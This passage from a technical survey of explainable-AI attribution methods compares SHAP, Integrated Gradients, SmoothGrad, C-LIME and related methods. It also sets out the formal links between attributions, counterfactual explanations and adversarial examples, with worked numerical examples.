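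Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that SHAP is sensitive to regions where the model is uncertain. But the added points also improved the classifier's estimates of the true probabilities away from the diagonal, so the SHAP values reflected a real change in the model. Whether that change should affect an explanation on the diagonal depends on what the user wants to know. Ward and colleagues say that SHAP is the right choice when one-feature jumps make sense.

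Straight lines can also pass through meaningless inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur, and that even a line between two realistic states can cross unphysical ones. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe a similar difficulty in explaining why two runs of a bank's credit-loss forecast differ. The loan files in the two runs may contain different loans, and no halfway point exists between such files. Exact SHAP avoids halfway states, but with $k$ inputs it needs up to $2^k - 2$ extra runs, and the mix of old and new inputs in each run must make economic sense.

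Zhang and colleagues use the data distribution to choose the integration path. They start from a simple reference distribution, such as random noise, and look for the flow that carries it to the data distribution with the least total movement, measured by average squared speed. They then trace each input back along this flow to its own reference point and integrate the model's gradient along that path. They note that in the ideal case these paths are straight lines, so the method differs from Integrated Gradients only in using a different baseline for each input. In practice, they approximate the flow with a neural network, and they do not claim that the resulting explanations are generally better than those of other path methods.

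The baseline also determines which features can get credit. With a black baseline, both Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign zero to every black pixel, because its $\delta_i$ is zero, even if the model recognises the object by its dark parts. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to reduce this dependence by averaging over baselines, constructing sets of them or weighting candidate baselines. A counterfactual can also serve as the baseline.

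Averaging over baselines can break completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions over baselines on the line between $x'$ and $x$. The attribution from a baseline at $c(s)$ uses only the gradients beyond $s$, so the average equals a single integral in which the gradient at $c(\alpha)$ is weighted by the probability that $s \le \alpha$. If $s$ is uniform, that weight is $\alpha$, and the attributions for the box are $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12)$. The missing $\tfrac14$ is the difference between the average output along the line and the output at the original baseline. The two features keep their ratio of 1 to 2 here, but in general the weighting increases the share of features that matter near the input relative to those that matter near the baseline.

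## General frameworks and what membership in one proves

The proofs so far each compare two methods. General frameworks describe many methods using a few settings, but methods with similar settings can still produce different numbers.

### Explanation as local function approximation

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju describe eight attribution methods as local function approximation, in which a simple model $g$ imitates the model $f$ around the input $x$:

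$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the permitted simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. Adding random noise $\xi$ to $x$ or multiplying $x$ by $\xi$ gives a perturbed input $x_\xi$, so the noise distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ determines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The loss is valid if its average is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree at every perturbed input.

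The framework uses two losses, squared error and gradient matching:

$$\bigl(f(x_\xi) - g(x_\xi)\bigr)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl\|\nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(x_\xi)\bigr\|^2.$$

Gradient matching can make $g$ match $f$ only up to a constant, because adding a constant does not change the gradient. It also misses jumps, so a constant $g$ has zero loss on the step function even though it does not follow the step.

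With additive noise and $g(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the gradient-matching loss is the average squared distance between $w$ and the gradients $\nabla f(x+\xi)$. The mean minimises this distance, so the optimal $w$ is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. This holds exactly for any finite sample. When the noise is normal, replacing the gradient-matching loss with squared error gives C-LIME, but showing that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree still requires Stein's lemma.

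| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x$ plus normal noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus normal noise | gradient matching |
| Gradient | $x$ plus normal noise that shrinks to zero | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $x$ times a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | $x$ times a random number close to 1 | gradient matching |
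| LIME | $x$ with random features set to zero, weighted by distance | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x$ with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | $x$ with one random feature kept | squared error |

The baseline here is zero, and other baselines require applying the noise to $x - x'$.

Han and colleagues also use the framework to design methods. Their example, SparseSmoothGrad, adds a penalty for every non-zero weight to SmoothGrad's loss. This problem has a closed-form solution, although they believe it has none and so suggest a special solver. The loss splits into a separate term for each feature, so each weight equals the feature's average gradient if the square of that gradient exceeds the penalty, and zero otherwise.

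### Two rows that need care

The table's row for Integrated Gradients multiplies every feature by the same random number $\alpha$. The model then has a single derivative, with respect to $\alpha$, and matching it determines only the sum of the weights. Fitting outputs along the line has the same problem.

The proof in the paper's appendix instead gives each feature its own $\xi_i$ and differentiates with respect to each one, which yields a term $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ for each feature. However, drawing the $\xi_i$ independently would spread the samples over the whole square and give $(\tfrac13, \tfrac12)$ for the running example $f = x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$. Obtaining Integrated Gradients requires differentiating as if the $\xi_i$ could vary separately and then setting them all to the same $\alpha$.

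Occlusion records how far the output drops when one feature is set to its baseline value. In the running example both drops are 1, so occlusion gives $(1, 1)$. The table's last row, taken literally, keeps one feature and removes the other, and fitting $g$ to those outputs gives $(0, 0)$. The appendix gets the right answer by fitting $g$ to the drops instead. But a linear function can match one drop per feature exactly, however nonlinear $f$ is. The loss can then be zero even when $f$ and $g$ disagree, which makes the loss invalid by the paper's own definition.

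### The no-free-lunch theorem

Let $D(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any $g$ in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over the whole input space. Han and colleagues prove that, however well an explanation $g^*$ fits one neighbourhood, its loss is at least $D(f, \mathcal{G})$ at some point in another neighbourhood. The proof takes the input where $g^*$ fits worst and uses the line from $x$ to that input as the new neighbourhood. The loss at that input is the worst-case loss of $g^*$, which is at least $D(f, \mathcal{G})$ by definition.

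For example, take $f(x) = x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 2, and explain it at $x = 0.5$ with the tangent $x - 0.25$. Within 0.1 of the input, the tangent is off by at most 0.01, but at $x = 2$ it is off by 2.25. Even the best straight line is off by 0.5 somewhere in the range.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. That is sound advice, but the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. In substance, it restates that no linear function fits a nonlinear one everywhere. Its proof doesn't use the explanation's good fit in the original neighbourhood, and the new neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody would submit. Nor does the theorem show that two particular methods must disagree.

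### Model recovery and completeness

When $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, $D(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and one explanation can fit every neighbourhood. Han and colleagues use this case to choose among methods. A method performs model recovery if, for some noise distribution of the type it uses, it returns $g^* = f$ whenever $f$ is in $\mathcal{G}$.

For $f = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ at $(10, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights $(2, 5)$ and pass the test. Integrated Gradients and SHAP fail it because they return the weights times the input's difference from the baseline, $(20, 5)$. The two groups of methods also rank the features in opposite orders.

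*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* attributes the failure to the loss. For the last five methods in the table, the loss compares $f(x_\xi)$ with $g(\xi)$, the simple model applied to the noise itself, instead of with $g(x_\xi)$. Switching $x_1$ on changes $\xi_1$ by 1 but $x_1$ by 10, so the fitted weight is 10 times the original. Using $g(x_\xi)$ recovers the original weights and removes the multiplication by the input difference from Integrated Gradients. The corrected loss can't determine the weight of a feature already at its baseline value, because the noise never changes that feature.

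Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the corrected version of Integrated Gradients for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for binary features. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

They raise another objection to on-off perturbations of continuous features. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so switching the feature between those values cannot distinguish it from a function that is always 0. But Integrated Gradients also gives 0 here, despite its continuous noise, because completeness requires attributions to sum to the change in output, and there is only one feature.

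The reply to the model-recovery test is that completeness is meant for a different question. The weights $(2, 5)$ show how quickly the output responds to a small change in each feature. Explaining why the output is 25 instead of 0 requires the contributions $20 + 5$, which depend on the input values as well as the weights. Sarpong and Commey call completeness "the closest the field has to a universal target".

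For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. With baseline $(1,0)$ it gives $(0, 1)$, because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

Model recovery is therefore a reason to prefer SmoothGrad for users who want slopes, but it does not count against SHAP for users who want shares. For a linear model, multiplying a slope by the input difference gives the share, and dividing the share by that difference gives the slope, unless the difference is zero. Model recovery gives no direct guidance for nonlinear models. Completeness applies to them, but it is a weak requirement because any division of the correct total satisfies it.

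### Removing features and counting interactions

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, start from feature removal instead of approximation. Functional ANOVA, a tool from statistics, writes a function as a constant plus effects of single features, pairs of features and larger groups:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x), \qquad f_S(x) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x).$$

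Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the effect $f_S$ is what $S$ adds beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. At a given input, $f_S$ equals the Harsanyi dividend of $S$ in the coalition game.

The decomposition depends on how one removes features, and the choices are the three already met with SHAP: baseline, marginal and conditional. The other setting is how much of each interaction to count towards a feature:

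- **Pure:** $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, which counts only the feature's own effect $f_i$.
- **Partial:** the Shapley value, which adds an equal share $f_S/|S|$ of every interaction that involves the feature.
- **Full:** $v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which adds every such interaction in full.

One of the paper's examples is $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, each of the five terms is an effect of size 1. The first feature's pure, partial and full attributions are $1$, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{6}$ and $3$. Across all three features, the pure attributions sum to 3, the partial ones to 5 and the full ones to 8. Only the partial sum equals the change in output, which is 5. Partial attributions also take the most computation, since a pure or full attribution needs the output for only two coalitions.

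The choice between pure, partial and full effects can change an attribution's sign. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a sentiment-analysis language model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive because it interacts with "bad" and "enjoyable".

Part of their classification is as follows:

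| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ArchAttribute | baseline SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
| Marginal | partial dependence plot | marginal SHAP, Expected Gradients | permutation importance |
| Conditional | M plot | conditional SHAP | PredDiff |

ArchAttribute measures the change in output from adding a feature or group of features to the baseline. The two plots show how the average output varies with a feature. PredDiff resembles Occlusion but averages over plausible replacement values, and permutation importance measures the loss of accuracy over a whole data set from shuffling a feature. The framework also covers other global measures, attributions to groups of features, and attributions to interactions.

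The classification puts Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP in the same cell, although they divide $x_1x_2^2$ differently. The paper's theorem on Taylor interactions shows that if the model equals its Taylor series around the baseline, the effect $f_S$ is the sum of all terms that involve exactly the features in $S$, because setting a feature to its baseline value eliminates every term that contains it. As the division of Taylor terms showed, Integrated Gradients also depends on the exponents within each term, which the classification leaves out.

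At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the functions $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ both have single-feature effects of 0 and an interaction of 1. Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ for the first and $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ for the second, so no rule for dividing up the effects at that input can reproduce it. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that some gradient-based methods work at a finer level than the effects they use, and describe gradient × input as "more than full" because it weights each term by the feature's exponent.

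### When the removal choices coincide

If the features are independent, conditional and marginal removal agree for every model. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that, for a linear model, marginal removal agrees with removal that uses the average input as the baseline, even when the features are correlated. The same holds for a multilinear model if the features are independent, because the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means.

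That last step fails when a feature is squared. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each has mean 1, but $x_2^2$ has mean 2. The mean output of $x_1x_2^2$ is therefore 2, while its output at the mean input is 1.

Correlation can separate the choices even for a very simple model. Let $f = x_1$, and let the two features follow a joint normal distribution with means 0, variances 1 and correlation 0.9. At the input $(1,1)$, baseline removal at the mean and marginal removal both assign 0 to the unused feature $x_2$, whichever degree of interaction one counts. Under conditional removal, observing $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.9, so the results are:

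| Conditional removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

The full effect of $x_1$ is small because removing $x_1$ leaves most of its information available in $x_2$. Fumagalli and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with four features, one of which did not affect the target. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave all four features similarly high pure effects and small full effects.

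These conditions make different ways of removing features equivalent, but they don't remove the differences between methods that include different degrees of feature interaction. For example, marginal and conditional SHAP are equal when features are independent, but independence alone doesn't make either equal to Occlusion.

### Broader classifications

Fumagalli and colleagues build on an earlier framework by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021). According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, that framework holds that many perturbation-based methods estimate a feature's importance by removing it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This principle connects SHAP with Occlusion but does not fit C-LIME or SmoothGrad, which shift features slightly without removing any, whereas local function approximation covers all four methods.

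The 2026 taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey is broader still. Its five settings are the value function (what a feature's absence means), the reference input, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The conservation rule applies to methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), that pass the output score backwards through a network layer by layer while keeping its total constant.

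Han and colleagues exclude such methods from local function approximation because two networks that compute the same function can receive different explanations. LRP can still agree with methods inside that framework. Sarpong and Commey list a proof that one version of LRP equals gradient × input for ReLU networks without bias terms. They also describe gradient × input as a one-step approximation to Integrated Gradients.

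For these networks the approximation is exact when the baseline is zero. Scaling the input by $\alpha > 0$ scales the output by $\alpha$, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, LRP (with a negligible stabilising constant), gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give $(2, -1)$. Baseline SHAP gives $(1.5, -0.5)$.

### What a shared framework proves

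Any list of numbers $\phi$ solves some optimisation problem, since it minimises $\sum_i(w_i - \phi_i)^2$. Writing a method as an optimisation therefore proves nothing about it unless the framework restricts the loss. Local function approximation does this through its validity condition, so membership is informative for methods whose formulations meet that condition. The formulations of SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not in general meet it for continuous inputs, because their losses use $g(\xi)$, so these two methods belong to the framework only in a looser sense.

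Even in a strict framework, a proof of membership covers only a specific formula, and papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad as the average of the gradient's absolute value, while other papers average the signed gradient. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is about $1.6\sigma$. Han and colleagues exclude unsigned gradients from their framework because such gradients cannot recover negative weights.

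Two methods need not share a cell in a classification to give the same explanations, and sharing one doesn't guarantee that they will. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use different losses, but their explanations agree in the limit for every Lipschitz model. Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP share a cell in the functional ANOVA table but give different attributions for $x_1x_2^2$.

A framework is more useful for finding why two methods give different results. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both average gradients. In the running example, each input minus its baseline is 1, so the gap between $(1+\sigma^2, 2)$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ comes entirely from where they take those gradients. Baseline SHAP and Occlusion remove features in the same way, so the gap between $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(1,1)$ comes from how much of the interaction each method assigns to each feature.

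When a theorem specifies the conditions under which two methods agree, their disagreement gives information about the model. If Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP disagree at any input for the same baseline, the model cannot be the sum of an additive and a multilinear function. If SmoothGrad and C-LIME still disagree with unlimited samples, the model is not Lipschitz. Sarpong and Commey's further claim, that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects those settings and not the model, is therefore too strong.

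Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that local function approximation lets researchers prove a result once and apply it to every method in the framework. Han and Lakkaraju co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent support. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every method in the framework, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them. The equalities between particular methods depend on features specific to them, such as the normal density in SmoothGrad or the independent masks behind SHAP.

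None of these frameworks connects attributions with counterfactual explanations. The eight methods in the local function approximation framework all return the weights of a linear model, and Fumagalli and colleagues list counterfactuals among the explanations their framework does not cover.

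## Proofs that connect attributions with counterfactual explanations

The change $c - x$ from an input $x$ to its counterfactual $c$ has one entry per feature, as an attribution does, so one can compare the two. For some models and distance functions, one can also calculate either from the other. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still treats attributions and counterfactuals as separate kinds of explanation, distinguishing attributions, which decompose a prediction, from methods that construct alternative inputs.

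### A linear model

Suppose a lender computes the score $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + b$, where $b$ is a constant, and approves a loan if the score is at least 0. One applicant has a score of $-2$. In Euclidean distance, the nearest approved input differs from the applicant's by $(0.6,\ 0.2)$, a change along the gradient $(3, 1)$. For any linear model with weights $w$ whose score has to rise by $m$, the shortest change is

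$$c - x = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all return $w$, which is proportional to the smallest change in the input, by Euclidean distance, that produces a counterfactual.

The match can disappear with another distance function. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual raises only $x_1$, by $\tfrac23$, because each unit of $x_1$ adds three times as much to the score as a unit of $x_2$. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each change by the feature's typical spread. If $x_2$ typically varies five times as much as $x_1$, the nearest counterfactual then raises only $x_2$, by 2.

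SHAP and Integrated Gradients can rank the features in the opposite order. If the applicant differs from the baseline by $(0.1,\ -2)$, both methods give $(0.3,\ -2)$. The score falls from $-0.3$ at the baseline to $-2$ for the applicant, and the applicant's low value of $x_2$ accounts for more than the whole fall. But getting a loan still takes a smaller change in $x_1$ than in $x_2$, measured in the model's units. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline recovers the weights, and hence the counterfactual, as long as no difference is zero.

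### The gradient at the counterfactual

For a nonlinear model, let $c$ be the nearest point in Euclidean distance at which the output equals the target $y$. The points with that output form a surface. If $c - x$ were not perpendicular to the surface at $c$, a small move along the surface would bring $c$ closer to $x$. The gradient at $c$ is also perpendicular to the surface. So if $f$ is smooth near $c$ and its gradient there is not zero,

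$$c - x = \mu\,\nabla f(c)$$

for some number $\mu$. The shortest change is parallel to the gradient at the counterfactual, which can differ from the gradient at the input.

In the running example, $f = x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a target of 0.5, the shortest change is about $(-0.105,\ -0.252)$, a ratio of 1 to 2.4. The gradient at the counterfactual, about $(0.559,\ 1.338)$, has the same ratio, but the gradient at the input is $(1, 2)$. SmoothGrad at the input gives $(1+\sigma^2,\ 2)$, which moves further from the counterfactual's direction as $\sigma$ grows, so no choice of $\sigma$ reproduces that direction.

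The error hardly matters here. Following the input's gradient until the output falls to 0.5 takes a change of length 0.2741, compared with 0.2735 for the shortest one. It can matter a great deal when the model bends between the input and the counterfactual. Take

$$f = x_1 + 10\max(0,\ x_2 - 1)$$

at $(0,0)$ with a target of 2. The gradient at the input is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $x_2$ is irrelevant, and following it leads to $(2, 0)$. The nearest counterfactual is about $(0.12,\ 1.19)$, only 1.19 away, and it changes $x_2$ ten times as much as $x_1$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ gives about $(1,\ 1.59)$ at the input, because some of its samples land beyond the bend.

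The point $(2, 0)$ also satisfies the gradient condition, since the gradient there is $(1, 0)$. The condition holds at every locally nearest point, so a point that satisfies it may not be the nearest overall. A gradient search that starts at the input would stop at $(2, 0)$. Wachter and colleagues restart their search from several random points to avoid this problem.

With an absolute-value cost, only the features whose partial derivatives at the counterfactual $c$ are largest in absolute value can change. In the running example, the counterfactual is $(1,\ 0.707)$, where the partial derivatives are 0.5 and 1.41, so only $x_2$ changes.

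C-LIME extends the Euclidean result to models without useful gradients because its coefficients at any point equal the gradient of the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ there. If $c$ is the nearest counterfactual for $f_\sigma$ instead of $f$, the change $c - x$ is therefore parallel to the C-LIME explanation at $c$, unless all the coefficients are zero. This holds for any model with bounded output, including decision trees. For Lipschitz models, it also holds with SmoothGrad. Both methods from the 2021 theorem can match a counterfactual exactly, but only if one runs them at the counterfactual and searches for it on the smoothed model.

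Some attribution methods use the gradient at a counterfactual. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines the Boundary-based Saliency Map as the gradient of a class score at the closest adversarial example, which is a slightly altered input that the model classifies differently. For a model with a single score, this attribution is the shortest counterfactual change multiplied by a constant. With several classes, the boundary is where two class scores are equal, so the shortest change is parallel to the gradient of their difference, and the gradient of one class score may have a different direction.

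The reason for moving to the boundary is the same as in the example with the bend. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains that the gradient at an input describes the linear region around it, and may reveal little about the decision if the boundary is far away.

### Counterfactual searches and adversarial attacks

Attacks that generate adversarial examples usually look for the smallest change that alters a prediction, as counterfactual searches do. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of search return the same point. Their theorems for gradient-based searches assume that the model's score is linear, or approximately linear near the input.

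They write Wachter's method as minimising $(f(c) - s)^2 + \lambda\|c - x\|^2$, where $s$ is the target score. With $m = s - f(x)$, the solution is

$$c - x = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\,w.$$

For every positive $\lambda$, this change points in the right direction but stops short of the target, reaching it only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The paper instead recommends $\lambda = \|w\|^2/(\|w\|^2 - 1)$, because its appendix mistakenly omits a factor of $1/\lambda$. For the lender, the recommended value is $\tfrac{10}{9}$, which changes the features by $(0.54,\ 0.18)$. The applicant's score is then $-0.2$, so the lender still denies the loan.

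Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this solution with two attacks. The first, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the squared distance plus a penalty, with weight $\kappa$, for remaining on the wrong side of the boundary. Its solution is $\kappa w$, which equals the shortest change if $\kappa = m/\|w\|^2$. The theorem covers only this value, but any larger $\kappa$ gives the same point because the penalty is zero once the input reaches the boundary. For the lender, any $\kappa$ of at least 0.2 gives the shortest change.

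The second attack, DeepFool, replaces the model with its linear approximation, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. On a linear model, one step takes it to the nearest counterfactual with a score of 0. On the running example, with the boundary at an output of 0.5, it ends at about $(0.880,\ 0.754)$, while the nearest counterfactual is $(0.895,\ 0.748)$. The two points are almost equally far from the input, but they differ, so the equality is specific to linear models.

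C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, and the Natural Adversarial Example method, which produces attacks, both search the latent space of a generative model so that their results resemble real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and the counterfactual search may change every feature. This result doesn't require a linear classifier, but the two methods can still find different solutions.

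In experiments on income, bail and credit data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violation of their bounds on the distance between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. They also ranked the features by the changes each method made. On the income and bail data, average rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 when both methods were gradient-based or both were generative. Most pairs of one gradient-based and one generative method had correlations between about 0.6 and 0.9. The experiments allowed every feature to change, which removes one of the main practical differences between recourse and an attack.

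Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and say that they differ only in what the changed quantities mean. An applicant can understand a change of income, whereas a faint change to thousands of pixels may alter a prediction without explaining anything to a person.

### Using the counterfactual as the baseline

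SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also use a counterfactual as their baseline. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original input and the counterfactual, and any feature that the counterfactual leaves unchanged gets an attribution of zero.

For the lender's applicant, take the nearest Euclidean counterfactual as baseline. Both methods give $(-1.8,\ -0.2)$, which adds up to the applicant's score of $-2$ compared with 0. The first feature now ranks first, as it does in the gradient. In every linear model, the share of the score difference that feature $i$ receives is

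$$\frac{w_i(c_i - x_i)}{m} = \frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{(c_i - x_i)^2}{\|c - x\|^2},$$

so it equals the feature's share of the squared distance to the counterfactual. The changes 0.6 and 0.2 have squares 0.36 and 0.04, which gives shares of 90 and 10 per cent.

In the running example, the baseline $(0.895,\ 0.748)$ gives the following attributions of the output difference of 0.5:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
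|---|---|---|
| Baseline SHAP | 0.082 | 0.418 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.419 |

The two methods give nearly the same result because they agree up to second order in the distance from the baseline. For this function they differ by $\delta_1\delta_2^2/6$, which is about 0.001 with $\delta = (0.105,\ 0.252)$, compared with $\tfrac16$ for the baseline $(0,0)$. The rule for linear models, which divides credit in proportion to the squared changes, is also nearly right. It would give $x_2$ 85 per cent of the credit, and the two methods give it 84 per cent.

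Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, from the same 2021 paper as the saliency map, uses the closest adversarial example as the baseline. The paper introduces this method because the closest boundary is only one piece of the model's decision surface, and integrating along the line to it can bring in other pieces. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) argues that baselines should be adversarial because the usual choice is arbitrary. If the baseline always changes the output, attribution becomes a search for the features that change the decision.

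Using a counterfactual as the baseline removes less arbitrariness than it seems to, because one still has to choose a distance function. In the running example, the counterfactual under absolute-value distance is $(1,\ 0.707)$. With that baseline, both methods attribute 0 to $x_1$ and the full 0.5 to $x_2$.

### When SHAP equals the frequency of changes

Counterfactuals can also produce an attribution without Shapley values. Mothilal and colleagues generate several counterfactuals for one input and score each feature by the fraction of them in which it changes. This score does not depend on how far the feature has to move. In one of their examples, a model predicts 1 if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$, and the input is $(1,1)$. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.12 changes the prediction, and so does lowering $x_2$ by 0.51. If a search returns these two counterfactuals, both features score one half.

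Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that such frequencies can equal SHAP values. They start from Counterfactual SHAP, which averages baseline SHAP over a set of counterfactuals, and impose three conditions:

1. The coalition game uses the model's decision, 0 or 1, instead of its score.
2. Each counterfactual distributes a total credit of 1, so if it changes $k$ features, each of them gets $1/k$.
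3. Each counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of its changed features, alone or together, brings back the original decision.

In the coalition game for one counterfactual that changes $k$ features, a present feature has its original value and an absent one has its counterfactual value. If the original decision is labelled 1, the decision is 0 when all $k$ changed features are absent. By the third condition, it returns to 1 as soon as any one of them is present. When features are added in random order, the first of the $k$ therefore causes the whole change from 0 to 1. Each of the $k$ is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, the same as its normalised frequency. Averaging over several counterfactuals preserves this equality.

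In the lender example, the first condition discards how much each feature contributes to the score. The counterfactual that changes the features by $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ is maximally sparse, meaning that no change is superfluous, since undoing either one leaves a score below 0. SHAP on the decision and the normalised frequency both give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, whereas SHAP on the score divides the credit 90 to 10. A maximally sparse counterfactual can still change many features. With 20 features of non-zero weight, the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance would change all 20, and each would get $\tfrac1{20}$ regardless of its weight.

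Without the second condition, the raw frequency gives each of the $k$ changed features a score of 1. These scores sum to $k$, although the decision changes by only 1.

For the third condition, Albini and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. The input is all ones, and the counterfactual sets $x_1$ to $x_4$ and a fifth feature, which the model ignores, to zero. The normalised frequency gives each of the five features $\tfrac15$. SHAP on the decision gives the first four $\tfrac7{12}$, $\tfrac3{12}$, $\tfrac1{12}$ and $\tfrac1{12}$, and the ignored feature zero.

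The paper misidentifies the maximally sparse counterfactuals in this example. It lists $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$, which are the smallest sets of features that keep the decision at 1. By the paper's definition, the smallest changes that reverse the decision are $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Averaging over these three, both methods now give the first four features $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac16$. These values still differ from the SHAP values from the original counterfactual. The theorem shows that two summaries of the same set of counterfactuals are equal, but using a different set can change both.

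An exact nearest counterfactual is always maximally sparse under Euclidean distance, or any other distance that shrinks when a changed feature is restored to its original value, provided the restored input is permitted. If restoring a feature kept the new decision, the restored input would be a closer counterfactual. Maximal sparsity, which Albini and colleagues call a strong requirement, can therefore only rule out counterfactuals found by approximate searches or by searches that reject a closer input as implausible.

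The absence of superfluous changes isn't strictly necessary for the two methods to agree, either. Suppose a decision reverses when at least two of three features change. A counterfactual that changes all three contains a superfluous change, but both methods still assign each feature $\tfrac13$ by symmetry. The paper gives an exact condition for a single counterfactual, but acknowledges that in practice this means requiring equal SHAP values for all the changed features.

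The paper also extends the theorem to other ways of sharing credit, including the Banzhaf value, but the extension fails for the ordinary Banzhaf value when $k$ is 3 or more. A changed feature affects the decision only if the other $k-1$ changed features are absent, so its Banzhaf value is $1/2^{k-1}$ instead of $1/k$. Rescaling the values to sum to 1 restores the equality.

Albini and colleagues tested how much each condition matters in practice by training tree-based models on one income and two credit data sets. For each input they took 100 nearby counterfactuals, then compared the feature rankings by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

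| Condition imposed | Correlation between rankings before and after |
|---|---|
| Normalising the frequencies | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Using the decision instead of the score | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Maximal sparsity, for SHAP | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Maximal sparsity, for frequencies | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Sparsity has the largest effect, particularly on the frequencies, which without it give credit to features that the model never used. Replacing the score with the decision does less harm than the lender's example suggests. One likely reason is that the average covers many counterfactuals. Each counterfactual splits its credit equally, but features that appear in more of them can still rank higher.

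*Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) connects the two ideas in the opposite direction, using counterfactuals to explain a Shapley value. It is about valuing data in data markets, and it does not establish an equality between attributions and counterfactuals of a model's predictions.

### Aumann-SHAP

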